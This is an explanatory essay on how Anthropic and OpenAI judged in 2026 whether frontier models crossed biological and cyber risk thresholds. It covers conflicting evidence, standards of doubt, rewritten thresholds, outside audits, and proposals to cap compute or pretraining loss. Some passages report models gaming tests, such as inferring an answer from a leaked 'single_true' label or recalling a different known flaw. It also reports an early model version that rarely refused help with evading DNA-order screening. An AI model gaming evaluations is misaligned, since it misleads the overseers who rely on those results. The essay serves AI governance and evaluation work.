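Most thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks have no numerical cut-off. The developer collects test scores, expert ratings and the results of exercises, and people then judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. A ranking reversal affects the decision only if it changes their minds. In the main biological and cyber decisions of 2026, different kinds of evidence often supported different conclusions, but the order of the models made almost no difference. The decisions depended much more on how much doubt the developer would accept.

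### Why developers moved away from fixed tests

Until October 2024, Anthropic chose in advance the tests that would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic explains in its policy's change log that such tests can miss new risks or flag a model well before it is dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. Under the new rule, staff had to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

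The new rule shifted the burden of proof. With a fixed test, a model that scores just below the cut-off needs no new safeguards, even if everyone suspects the test is too hard. Under the new rule, staff who suspected this would struggle to show that the model could go without new safeguards, so the safeguards would be required.

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future capability levels and instead asked for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It had concluded that it could not yet specify the deciding tests in detail. Anthropic acknowledges that a drawback of this flexibility is that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

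Fixed tests do stop being useful quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both tests it used to identify High cyber capability, because models had saturated them. It also retired a test in which a model had to find the one protein in five that binds to a target. The model was not supposed to know that there was only one, but some interim versions worked it out from a label containing "single_true". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. In at least one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

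Even tests that work can suggest danger without proving it. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts average 0.22, and it passed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on two longer virology tasks. But on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic also doubts that this test shows whether a design would work. The company says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has crossed its threshold for non-novel weapons, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as having done so.

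### Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion on its higher biological threshold, CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. The table gives the main evidence from the system card Anthropic published on September 1, 2026.

| Evidence | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties, compared with 57 people from the field | Average above the 75th percentile of the human participants on both parts |
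| Predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a specialised program |
| Experts' ratings of how much the model helped, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 in biology; in chemistry, two experts compared it to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0 |
| Defensive planning by five teams | Graders could not reliably tell specialist teams from generalist ones |
| Weapon-design exercise by Anthropic's science fellows | Plans only marginally feasible |

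The automated tests suggested danger, but most of the expert evidence suggested the opposite. Anthropic resolved the conflict by treating both automated tests as early indicators, which it calls "necessary but insufficient". A model that fails one is unlikely to replace a specialist, but a model that passes may still lack other skills the specialist has. High scores therefore could not overturn Anthropic's verdict, although low scores would have supported it.

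A rating of 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet given one to any model. Mythos 5.1 would therefore fall short of the threshold however Anthropic combined the ratings, even if it counted only the highest. If a rating of 3, for help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, were enough, two of the three chemists' assessments would have indicated that the model crossed the threshold. A 4 is the better match because the threshold concerns world-leading specialists. But with only three chemists, who judged the model anywhere from useless to expert-level, the choice of experts could matter as much as the choice of tasks.

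The team exercise comes closest to testing the threshold directly. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed.

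Five teams are too few to show much about whether a model can stand in for specialists, though the result seems to suggest that it can. If there were no difference between the two groups, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten, so even that outcome would have been weak evidence of a specialist advantage. The specialists were also not world-leading, and the teams only had to produce a plan. Anthropic had good reason not to treat the exercise as proof that the model had crossed the threshold, but for the same reasons the exercise offers little reassurance that it had not.

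Anthropic based its verdict mainly on four weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, accepted users' assumptions and gave them overly optimistic plans, sometimes misreported published findings, and proposed laboratory work that ignored limits on space and staff. Better prompts and tools helped somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Most of the experts used an earlier version without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects these weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. This elicitation problem could have made the model look safer than it is, and Anthropic says it modestly lowers its confidence.

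The card also contains a real ranking reversal, on the virology test where experts average 0.22. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version of the test. After Anthropic updated the test's software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Both models scored more than twice the expert average on both versions, so the reversal could not affect a trigger decision.

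Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 but still restricted access to the model's help with dual-use biology, research that could serve both medicine and weapons. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic had planned much the same restriction for models that did cross the threshold. If a model crossed it, Anthropic also planned to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

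### Mythos 5.2 and the larger team exercise

Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

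If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the teams about seven times as fast. But the threshold is whether a model can replace a rare specialist, and a team can work much faster without gaining a specialist's judgement. A team of specialists on these viruses submitted the report with the best overall score, and no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model exaggerated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again ruled that the model had not crossed CB-2.

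### OpenAI's verdicts on Astra

OpenAI publishes cut-offs for many of its biological tests, but it calls them "indicative" and does not base its decision on them alone. For the High level, it used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, reasoning that novices mainly lack practical skill.

| Test | Cut-off | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
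| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that people learn in the laboratory | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound on its ability. Astra passed three of the four tests by that measure but only two by its raw scores, so under a rule that required passing most tests, the verdict would have depended on the scoring method. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because models may have saturated them, which would leave one pass and one failure. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

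Astra fell short on all four tests for Critical biological capability. It also fell short on two older tests, which OpenAI had begun replacing before it tested Astra. OpenAI reported the older tests' results one last time, so readers can see that the change of tests did not affect the verdict. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on both older tests, but this did not affect the verdict either, because both models were far below the cut-offs.

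The position of the cut-off mattered more. Both companies use tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, in which a model predicts which viral shells will assemble. Anthropic counts a result as notable if the model, working without extra data, beats a specialised program. In OpenAI's version, that program scores 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528, but OpenAI set the cut-off at 0.600. Astra would have passed if OpenAI had used the program's score as the cut-off, as Anthropic does. The companies give models different data and score them differently, so their results are not directly comparable. OpenAI calls its cut-off preliminary. It based the cut-offs for the three newer tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that setting a cut-off for these tests "is difficult".

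In cybersecurity, two groups of testers got conflicting results. OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges set by the security company Irregular, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its defences in place), and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts, who supervised Astra but gave it no ideas, watched it break into a widely used browser and a hardened operating system.

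OpenAI does not explain how it reconciled these results, but they are compatible. Its experts let Astra use the web and up to 64 copies of itself, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. A success under favourable conditions shows that the model has the ability, and a failure under other conditions doesn't disprove that. Astra first broke the browser after 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to break the official release. One of the two ways to reach Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether a few successes showed a general ability.

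EconoTimes reported that in November OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the same ratings, Critical for cyber and High for biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes "mixed changes" from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. SecureBio's results for the first Astra had also been mixed, with the highest score yet on one virology test and a score six points below Sol's on another. Since OpenAI already treated the earlier models as High, mixed changes gave it no clear reason to raise or lower the new model's rating.

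### When a developer cannot rule out danger

In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic was uncertain whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but applied the protections because it could not rule out the danger. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model of the same generation, still had only lighter protections in February 2026, according to Anthropic.

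OpenAI used the same standard in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Tests were still under way, but OpenAI tightened its controls at once. It announced its firm ruling on September 1, more than three weeks later. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those weeks without the extra protection. Google DeepMind has written "cannot rule out" into its threshold for models that might evade oversight.

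Mixed results are less dangerous under this standard than under one that requires proof that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose one team estimates from its tests that a model has a 15% chance of being dangerous, and another team estimates 60%. A developer that acts whenever the chance exceeds 10% would apply safeguards on either estimate. A developer that requires 90% certainty would apply them on neither, even though the model may well be dangerous.

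The teams can still disagree if the chance is close to the developer's limit, but the cost of disagreement differs. Suppose again that a missed trigger is nine times as bad as a false one, with costs of 9 and 1. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, then

expected cost of adding safeguards = 1 − p

expected cost of leaving them off = 9p.

At a 10% chance, adding safeguards and leaving them off both have an expected loss of 0.9, so it hardly matters which team prevails. At 90%, the expected loss is 0.1 with safeguards and 8.1 without them. A standard that demands near-certainty therefore makes the decision depend on the choice of tests at the probabilities where a wrong decision does the most harm.

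Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so a developer applying this standard needs some idea of how small a chance is acceptable. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attached a percentage to the decisions described here. As tests saturate, they also provide less evidence that a model is safe, so every later model will tend to need the safeguards. That is tolerable when the safeguards are filters on a narrow range of biological questions, but much less so if they require a halt to development.

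Anthropic also applies the standard differently at its two biological thresholds. When it is in doubt about the lower one, it treats a model as having crossed. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher one, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The October 2024 rule required a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. It's hard to see how Anthropic could have made that case for Mythos 5, since it says in the same system card that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The different treatment of doubt affected this verdict more than any ranking reversal could have.

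### What result would have changed the verdict?

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Mowshowitz sees a series of modest improvements, each too small to justify a different verdict, and doubts that this method will give advance warning of a real leap in capability.

The complaint is fair when applied to Anthropic's team exercises, because it is unclear whether a feasibility score of 5 out of 10, 8 out of 10, or any other score would have been enough to show that a model had crossed the threshold. It applies less to the expert ratings, because a 4 on their scale matches the threshold's wording. If several experts gave a model a 4, Anthropic would have difficulty explaining why it decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

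The list of weaknesses that count against a crossing can also grow. Mythos 5.1 still had the two that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5, and Anthropic added two more. For example, Mythos 5.1 had improved and almost never invented references, but it sometimes misstated what real studies had found, and Anthropic counted that against a crossing instead. A defender can reply that a specialist needs all these skills, so a model that lacks any one of them hasn't crossed the threshold. But unless Anthropic settles the list in advance, it can always find another weakness in the next model.

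gentic.news argues that the poor quality of the measurements itself biases developers towards finding that a model has not crossed. If a developer declares a crossing only on clear evidence, weak tests will usually produce a negative verdict, whatever the model can do. This describes Anthropic's approach to CB-2 better than OpenAI's approach to the High level, where doubtful results counted towards a crossing.

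OpenAI's indicative cut-offs partly meet the demand for a numerical threshold. Readers can see that Astra missed one Critical cut-off by 0.072 and others by much more. But because the cut-offs are only indicative, meeting one might not have changed the verdict. In the contents of its November card, OpenAI describes its main biological tests as "used to assess" High and Critical capabilities. It describes the cybersecurity tests only as "used to inform the assessment", which leaves more room for judgement.

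OpenAI has also added exploratory tests. In one of the tests Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, a model has to predict which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. The label "exploratory" is sensible while nobody knows what a high score means, but it would be a problem if developers used it because a test's results were alarming.

### Rewritten thresholds

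Critics also suspect developers of rewriting thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic's change to CB-2 best supports this suspicion. As of February 2026, a model would cross this threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic judged at the time that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give such help to well-resourced attackers. In May, version 3.3 of the policy instead required that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic described this as a clarification rather than a substantive change.

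Anthropic released Mythos 5 after the rewording. It stated that the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, which comes close to the February definition, so the verdict might have been different under that wording. But the old threshold required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, and Anthropic did not say in its statement whether the model could help that much. The new threshold is stricter in this respect, since damage on the scale of COVID-19 is enough. Even so, the change probably mattered more than the word "clarification" suggests. It had less effect on safeguards, because Anthropic extended its protections for Mythos 5 anyway.

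An earlier revision is harder to interpret. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and operate without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the original threshold for these abilities did not justify those safeguards. Reaching it would now lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require them. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. The revision may have been a sensible correction of a threshold set before Anthropic understood the threat well, but to an outsider such a correction looks much like a weakened commitment.

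Developers do not always move a threshold when a model reaches it. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August 2026, so it could have changed the definition of Critical before ruling on Astra. Instead, it applied the wording it had adopted in April 2025, even though this meant delaying parts of Astra's development and release.

### Written reasons and outside reviewers

Those who defend judgement rely on published reasoning and outside review as checks on it. Published reasoning does make some errors visible. Because OpenAI gave both raw and adjusted scores, readers can see that one of Astra's three passes depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. OpenAI also published Irregular's failed attacks, which weaken its case that Astra had reached Critical. Mowshowitz could accept Anthropic's biological verdict on Mythos 5.2 and reject its verdict on automated research because Anthropic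 had given separate reasons for each.

Outside testing has led OpenAI to change a model before release. In October 2026, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused to help with evading DNA suppliers' checks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. The finding concerned the model's safeguards, not whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

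Outsiders have less influence on that question. For Mythos 5.1, outside experts supplied ratings and independent graders marked the team exercise, but Anthropic decided what the results meant. Under version 3.0 of its policy, separate internal reviewers criticise each risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. Anthropic says it is working towards full outside review of these reports as an experiment. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but this check does not assess whether its verdicts were right.

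## Rules that make a trigger depend less on the choice of tasks

Several rules, some in use and some only proposed, would make it harder for a developer to choose its verdict by choosing its tests. Some govern how the developer tests a model or what it must do with the results. Others replace tests of ability with a quantity such as the computing power used in training. Either kind can make verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate.

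### Fixing the tests in advance

One rule requires the developer to list its tests, setups, graders, cut-offs and aggregation rule before training ends, give a dated copy to the public or an outside body, and apply the list as written. This stops the developer from picking the combination that gives a convenient verdict after seeing the scores. The verdict still depends on the choice of tests, because a different list fixed just as early might have led to the opposite conclusion.

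A deadline for choosing the list of tests would be safer if it fell before the first test of any version of the new model, rather than at the end of training. Developers test interim versions of a model, so a team that settles its list in the final week of training may already know which tests the model will pass.

Until October 2024, Anthropic chose in advance the tests that would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. It stopped because the tests went out of date too quickly. Developers also have to repair faulty tests, as OpenAI did when a label gave away an answer. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, permits changes if a committee approves them at least two weeks before the developer adopts them. The developer also publishes each change and keeps a log. Developers could also report a model's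 results on both the old and the new tests, which would show whether the repair had changed the conclusion.

### Publishing every reasonable analysis

A developer could list the defensible options for each choice and work out the verdict for every combination, instead of settling on one. Three ways of combining scores, four prompts, two graders and two ways of counting refusals give 48 verdicts. If 46 of them put the model above the threshold, the choice of analysis hardly matters, but if only 26 do, readers know that the developer could have defended either verdict. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. METR did something similar when it showed how its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied with its assumptions.

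Recalculating an average takes almost no work, but each extra prompt requires another run of the tests. More seriously, the developer still decides which options are reasonable. Suppose a model scores above the threshold on all four prompts under one grader and on none of them under another, so half of the eight analyses indicate a crossing. If the developer adds eight more prompts for the second grader only, and none of those indicates a crossing, the share falls to a quarter. Listing results separately for each grader would expose this and show that the disagreement comes from the grading.

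A developer that publishes all the analyses still needs a rule for deciding whether to apply safeguards. For example, it could apply them if the model is above the threshold in more than a tenth of the analyses. The developer must choose this cutoff based on how cautious it wants to be, because the share of analyses above the threshold is not the probability that the model is dangerous.

### Letting the strongest result decide

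A developer that follows this rule tries several prompts, tools and budgets for each ability and counts only the best score. This removes most of the instability caused by weak elicitation.

METR's template counts failure on a task as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails after a serious effort to make it succeed, of the kind a malicious person with a full copy of the model might make. That effort can include training the model on harmful tasks, connecting it to the most useful tools and letting several copies work together. It takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and it can leave the developer with a more dangerous version of the model to guard.

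The main objection is that the search for a better setup has no natural end. A team that tries 50 setups will usually find a higher maximum than a team that tries five, so the two can still disagree. The policy would have to set a search budget, preferably one that matches the resources of the attacker described in the threshold.

The cut-off also has to assume the same effort as the developer's own test. The template lists example scores on a test of laboratory procedures, including 57.4% for GPT-4o and 73.1% for o1-preview. Each model got 32 attempts at each question, and the tester counted its most common answer. A developer that based its cut-off on those scores but gave its own model only one attempt per question would make the cut-off harder to reach.

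### Giving the tests to outsiders

Independent testers have less reason than the developer to prefer a particular verdict, and the developer cannot train its model on questions it has never seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors define the measures and criteria themselves, instead of only checking those the company selected. Under METR's template, an outside organisation and an internal committee would decide which dangerous capabilities the developer can rule out.

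Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measures.

Outside testing takes time and requires access to secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

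Outside auditors also have to choose tests, and two competent auditors may choose differently. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. The public may also be unable to check the result. After its work at Anthropic, METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what it had agreed to withhold. Brundage and colleagues would send complete reports to boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

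### Early warnings and safeguards that stay on

METR's template asks developers to publish two scores for each dangerous capability. The first is an early-warning score, below which the developer is confident that a model has not crossed the threshold. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model that had crossed the threshold would score. If these are 45 and 60, and a model scores between 48 and 56 depending on the task variant, a team using any of the variants would find that the model had passed the early-warning score and needed closer study.

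An early warning is a safety margin with milder consequences than a full trigger, so a false alarm leads only to extra testing. The choice of variant can still change the outcome for a model that averages about 45. The rule also becomes less useful once most new models pass the early-warning score, because the developer then has to examine all of them closely, and the verdict depends on that examination instead of the published numbers.

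Under another rule, a developer that has applied safeguards to a line of models could not remove them just because of a lower score on a later test. This would prevent the developer from repeatedly adding and removing safeguards as scores fluctuate around the cut-off. Anthropic's plan to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons is similar.

The rule also makes mistaken triggers permanent. In the earlier worked example, a harmless model that averaged 46 wrongly crossed the cut-off of 50 in 16% of tests with four variants. If a developer tests five such models in succession, each with new variants, the chance that at least one sets off the safeguards is 58% (1 − 0.84⁵). If the five models are dangerous and each average 52, the chance that none sets off the safeguards is 0.3% (0.31⁵). Accepting more false triggers in exchange for fewer misses is attractive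 only if the safeguards impose little burden. A developer could soften the rule by removing safeguards when it has a separate argument for doing so, such as that it had misunderstood the threat.

### Carrying over a finding only when no test is worse

A developer could adopt a rule that a safety finding carries over to a new model only if that model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant test. Under this rule, an average or a general index could not hide a gain in one dangerous skill. METR's template is looser because it sometimes allows a developer to argue that a model lacks an ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of an assessed model.

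However, the template also limits its lighter rules for less advanced developers to models that nobody has specially trained on chemical or biological data. The model in the earlier example that was weaker overall but stronger in biology would therefore not have qualified, whatever tests the developer used.

The "no test" rule lets a developer skip the full assessment if a new model beats the reference model on no test. Taken literally, it would rarely apply. A weaker model with an 80% chance of scoring lower on each of ten independent tests would score lower on all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the developer would usually have to repeat the full assessment because of chance. If the rule ignores gains smaller than two standard errors, even a model exactly as capable as the reference can skip the assessment about 79% of the time. The developer then has to compare every new model with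 the last one it fully assessed, because otherwise a series of small gains could add up unnoticed.

Carrying over a finding also assumes that circumstances haven't changed. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the conditions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one of those conditions no longer holds. A finding about a model without internet access would lapse when the developer connected the model, or its successor, to the internet.

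### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws first screen models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, instead of by tests of ability. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

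A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model) and each token, or fragment of text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This model would exceed the EU's threshold and be well below California's. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same count, and they can estimate it before training starts.

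However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and at best an initial filter. A compute threshold can miss a small model with a dangerous skill and flag many large, harmless ones. It also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of effective compute, developers can match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years later.

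A further problem, raised in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), was that the laws of the time largely assumed developers would make models more capable by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers were turning instead to methods that let a finished model reason for longer, which can improve performance without adding to the computation counted as training.

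Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable, rather than the amount used for one model. This would cover work that a count for a single training run leaves out, but someone would have to decide which work to include. They would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress, because companies could relabel their work to avoid the limit.

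### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a yardstick that takes better training methods into account. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare how well their models predict text. Pretraining loss measures the errors in those predictions:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

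where n is the number of tokens in a text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.69, perplexity is about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better.

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7.

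*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposed rule under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross the first one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The safeguard would have to exist before a model reached the limit, even if nobody had shown that such a model was dangerous.

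Loss has an advantage over most tests because it keeps falling as models improve and does not saturate as a set of exam questions does. It also requires no choice of dangerous tasks. However, it depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. If a model's errors over a 1,000-token text add up to 900, the loss is 0.90. If another developer's system splits the same text into 1,300 tokens with the same total error, the loss is 0.69, which is inside the range Pachocki warns about. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

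This problem is fairly easy to solve. Developers can divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily prepare a shared text for all companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence that the choice of text would matter little. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained versions of 19 open-weight models on three separate collections of web pages, code and other material, correcting for the models' different tokens. Results from the three collections correlated strongly.

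### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that uses rewards. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

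| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

In the table, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's capability index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses, but their index scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. GPT-4.5 is ahead of o3 on loss but 12 points behind it on the index, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3.

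Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a capable model built never to write the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite. A developer could also do this more subtly. Suppose a rare symbol makes up one in every 500 tokens, and the developer trains the model to give it such a low probability that each appearance adds 50 to the total loss. The average loss rises by 0.1, so a model with a true loss of 0.70 is measured at 0.80, though it is just as good at everything else. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training data and retrain the model briefly to see whether its loss falls.

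The third drawback is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Anthropic adds in its reply, cited in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), that companies could also use the time to find better training methods. They would then have unused improvements ready when the limit rose or a company broke it.

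oaoage reports that Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan wants evaluators inside the companies as well as independent testers, and thinks scrutiny by regulators might discourage gaming. These proposals partly answer Mowshowitz (2026), who complained four days earlier in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

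Using several measures makes it harder for a blind spot in one of them to decide the outcome. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also argues for using several measures to track automated research. It proposes 14, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert oversight, and argues that none is good enough alone. But Kaplan's approach, unlike Pachocki's, requires someone to choose the tests behind "overall capability" and decide what to do if that measure passes its limit while the others do not.

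### A steady measure that tracks danger poorly

Kaplan's comparison relies on Anthropic's own index, which may heavily weight the programming tasks that reinforcement learning improves most. Ivanov's study is a useful check because it uses Epoch's public index and models from other developers. Among models with the same pretraining loss, index scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Among the most capable public models, they rose by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress came without any improvement in loss.

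If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, from 27 points on the index over two years to about 14. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to them, particularly if a limit pushed companies to work harder on the later stages of training.

Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models learned to reason at length in that period. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, so it may be a better guide to current models than it was to those of 2024 and 2025.

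A metric can therefore be stable and still measure danger poorly. Ivanov got much the same loss results from web pages and from code, while most capability tests lack such agreement between variants. Yet models with identical losses differed in what they could do. Loss also combines all kinds of prediction, so it cannot show whether a model has learned to design a virus or break into a network. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and writes of the abilities expected at a loss near 0.7, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be".

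Pachocki also lists the proposal's neglect of later training as a weakness and wants limits to use "other measurements" too, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit on loss alone. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but still favour such a limit because they think AI development should slow down now. They therefore care little that a given loss doesn't correspond to a known danger, but this matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether a particular model needs protection against bioterrorists.

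### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer wants to know whether Model J has crossed a cyberattack threshold with a cut-off of 60. The developer has already found that a reference model is below the threshold.

| Test | Reference model, best setup | Model J, standard setup | Model J, best setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 54 | 50 | 57 |
| Writing working attacks | 56 | 48 | 63 |
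| Moving through a network | 53 | 41 | 46 |
| Avoiding detection | 49 | 40 | 42 |
| Average | 53 | 44.8 | 52 |

If the developer announced in advance that it would average the four tests in the standard setup, Model J has not crossed the threshold. If the strongest result decides, Model J has crossed it, because it scored 63 for writing attacks. A third rule lets the developer carry over the reference model's finding only when Model J is no better on any test. Model J does better on at least one, so under this rule the developer has to do a full assessment.

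Two competent teams applying any one of these rules would reach the same verdict, so none of the verdicts is arbitrary in the sense used so far. But different rules give different verdicts. A developer that adopts one has moved the important choice from testing the model to writing the policy, when it at least has to choose before it knows the scores.

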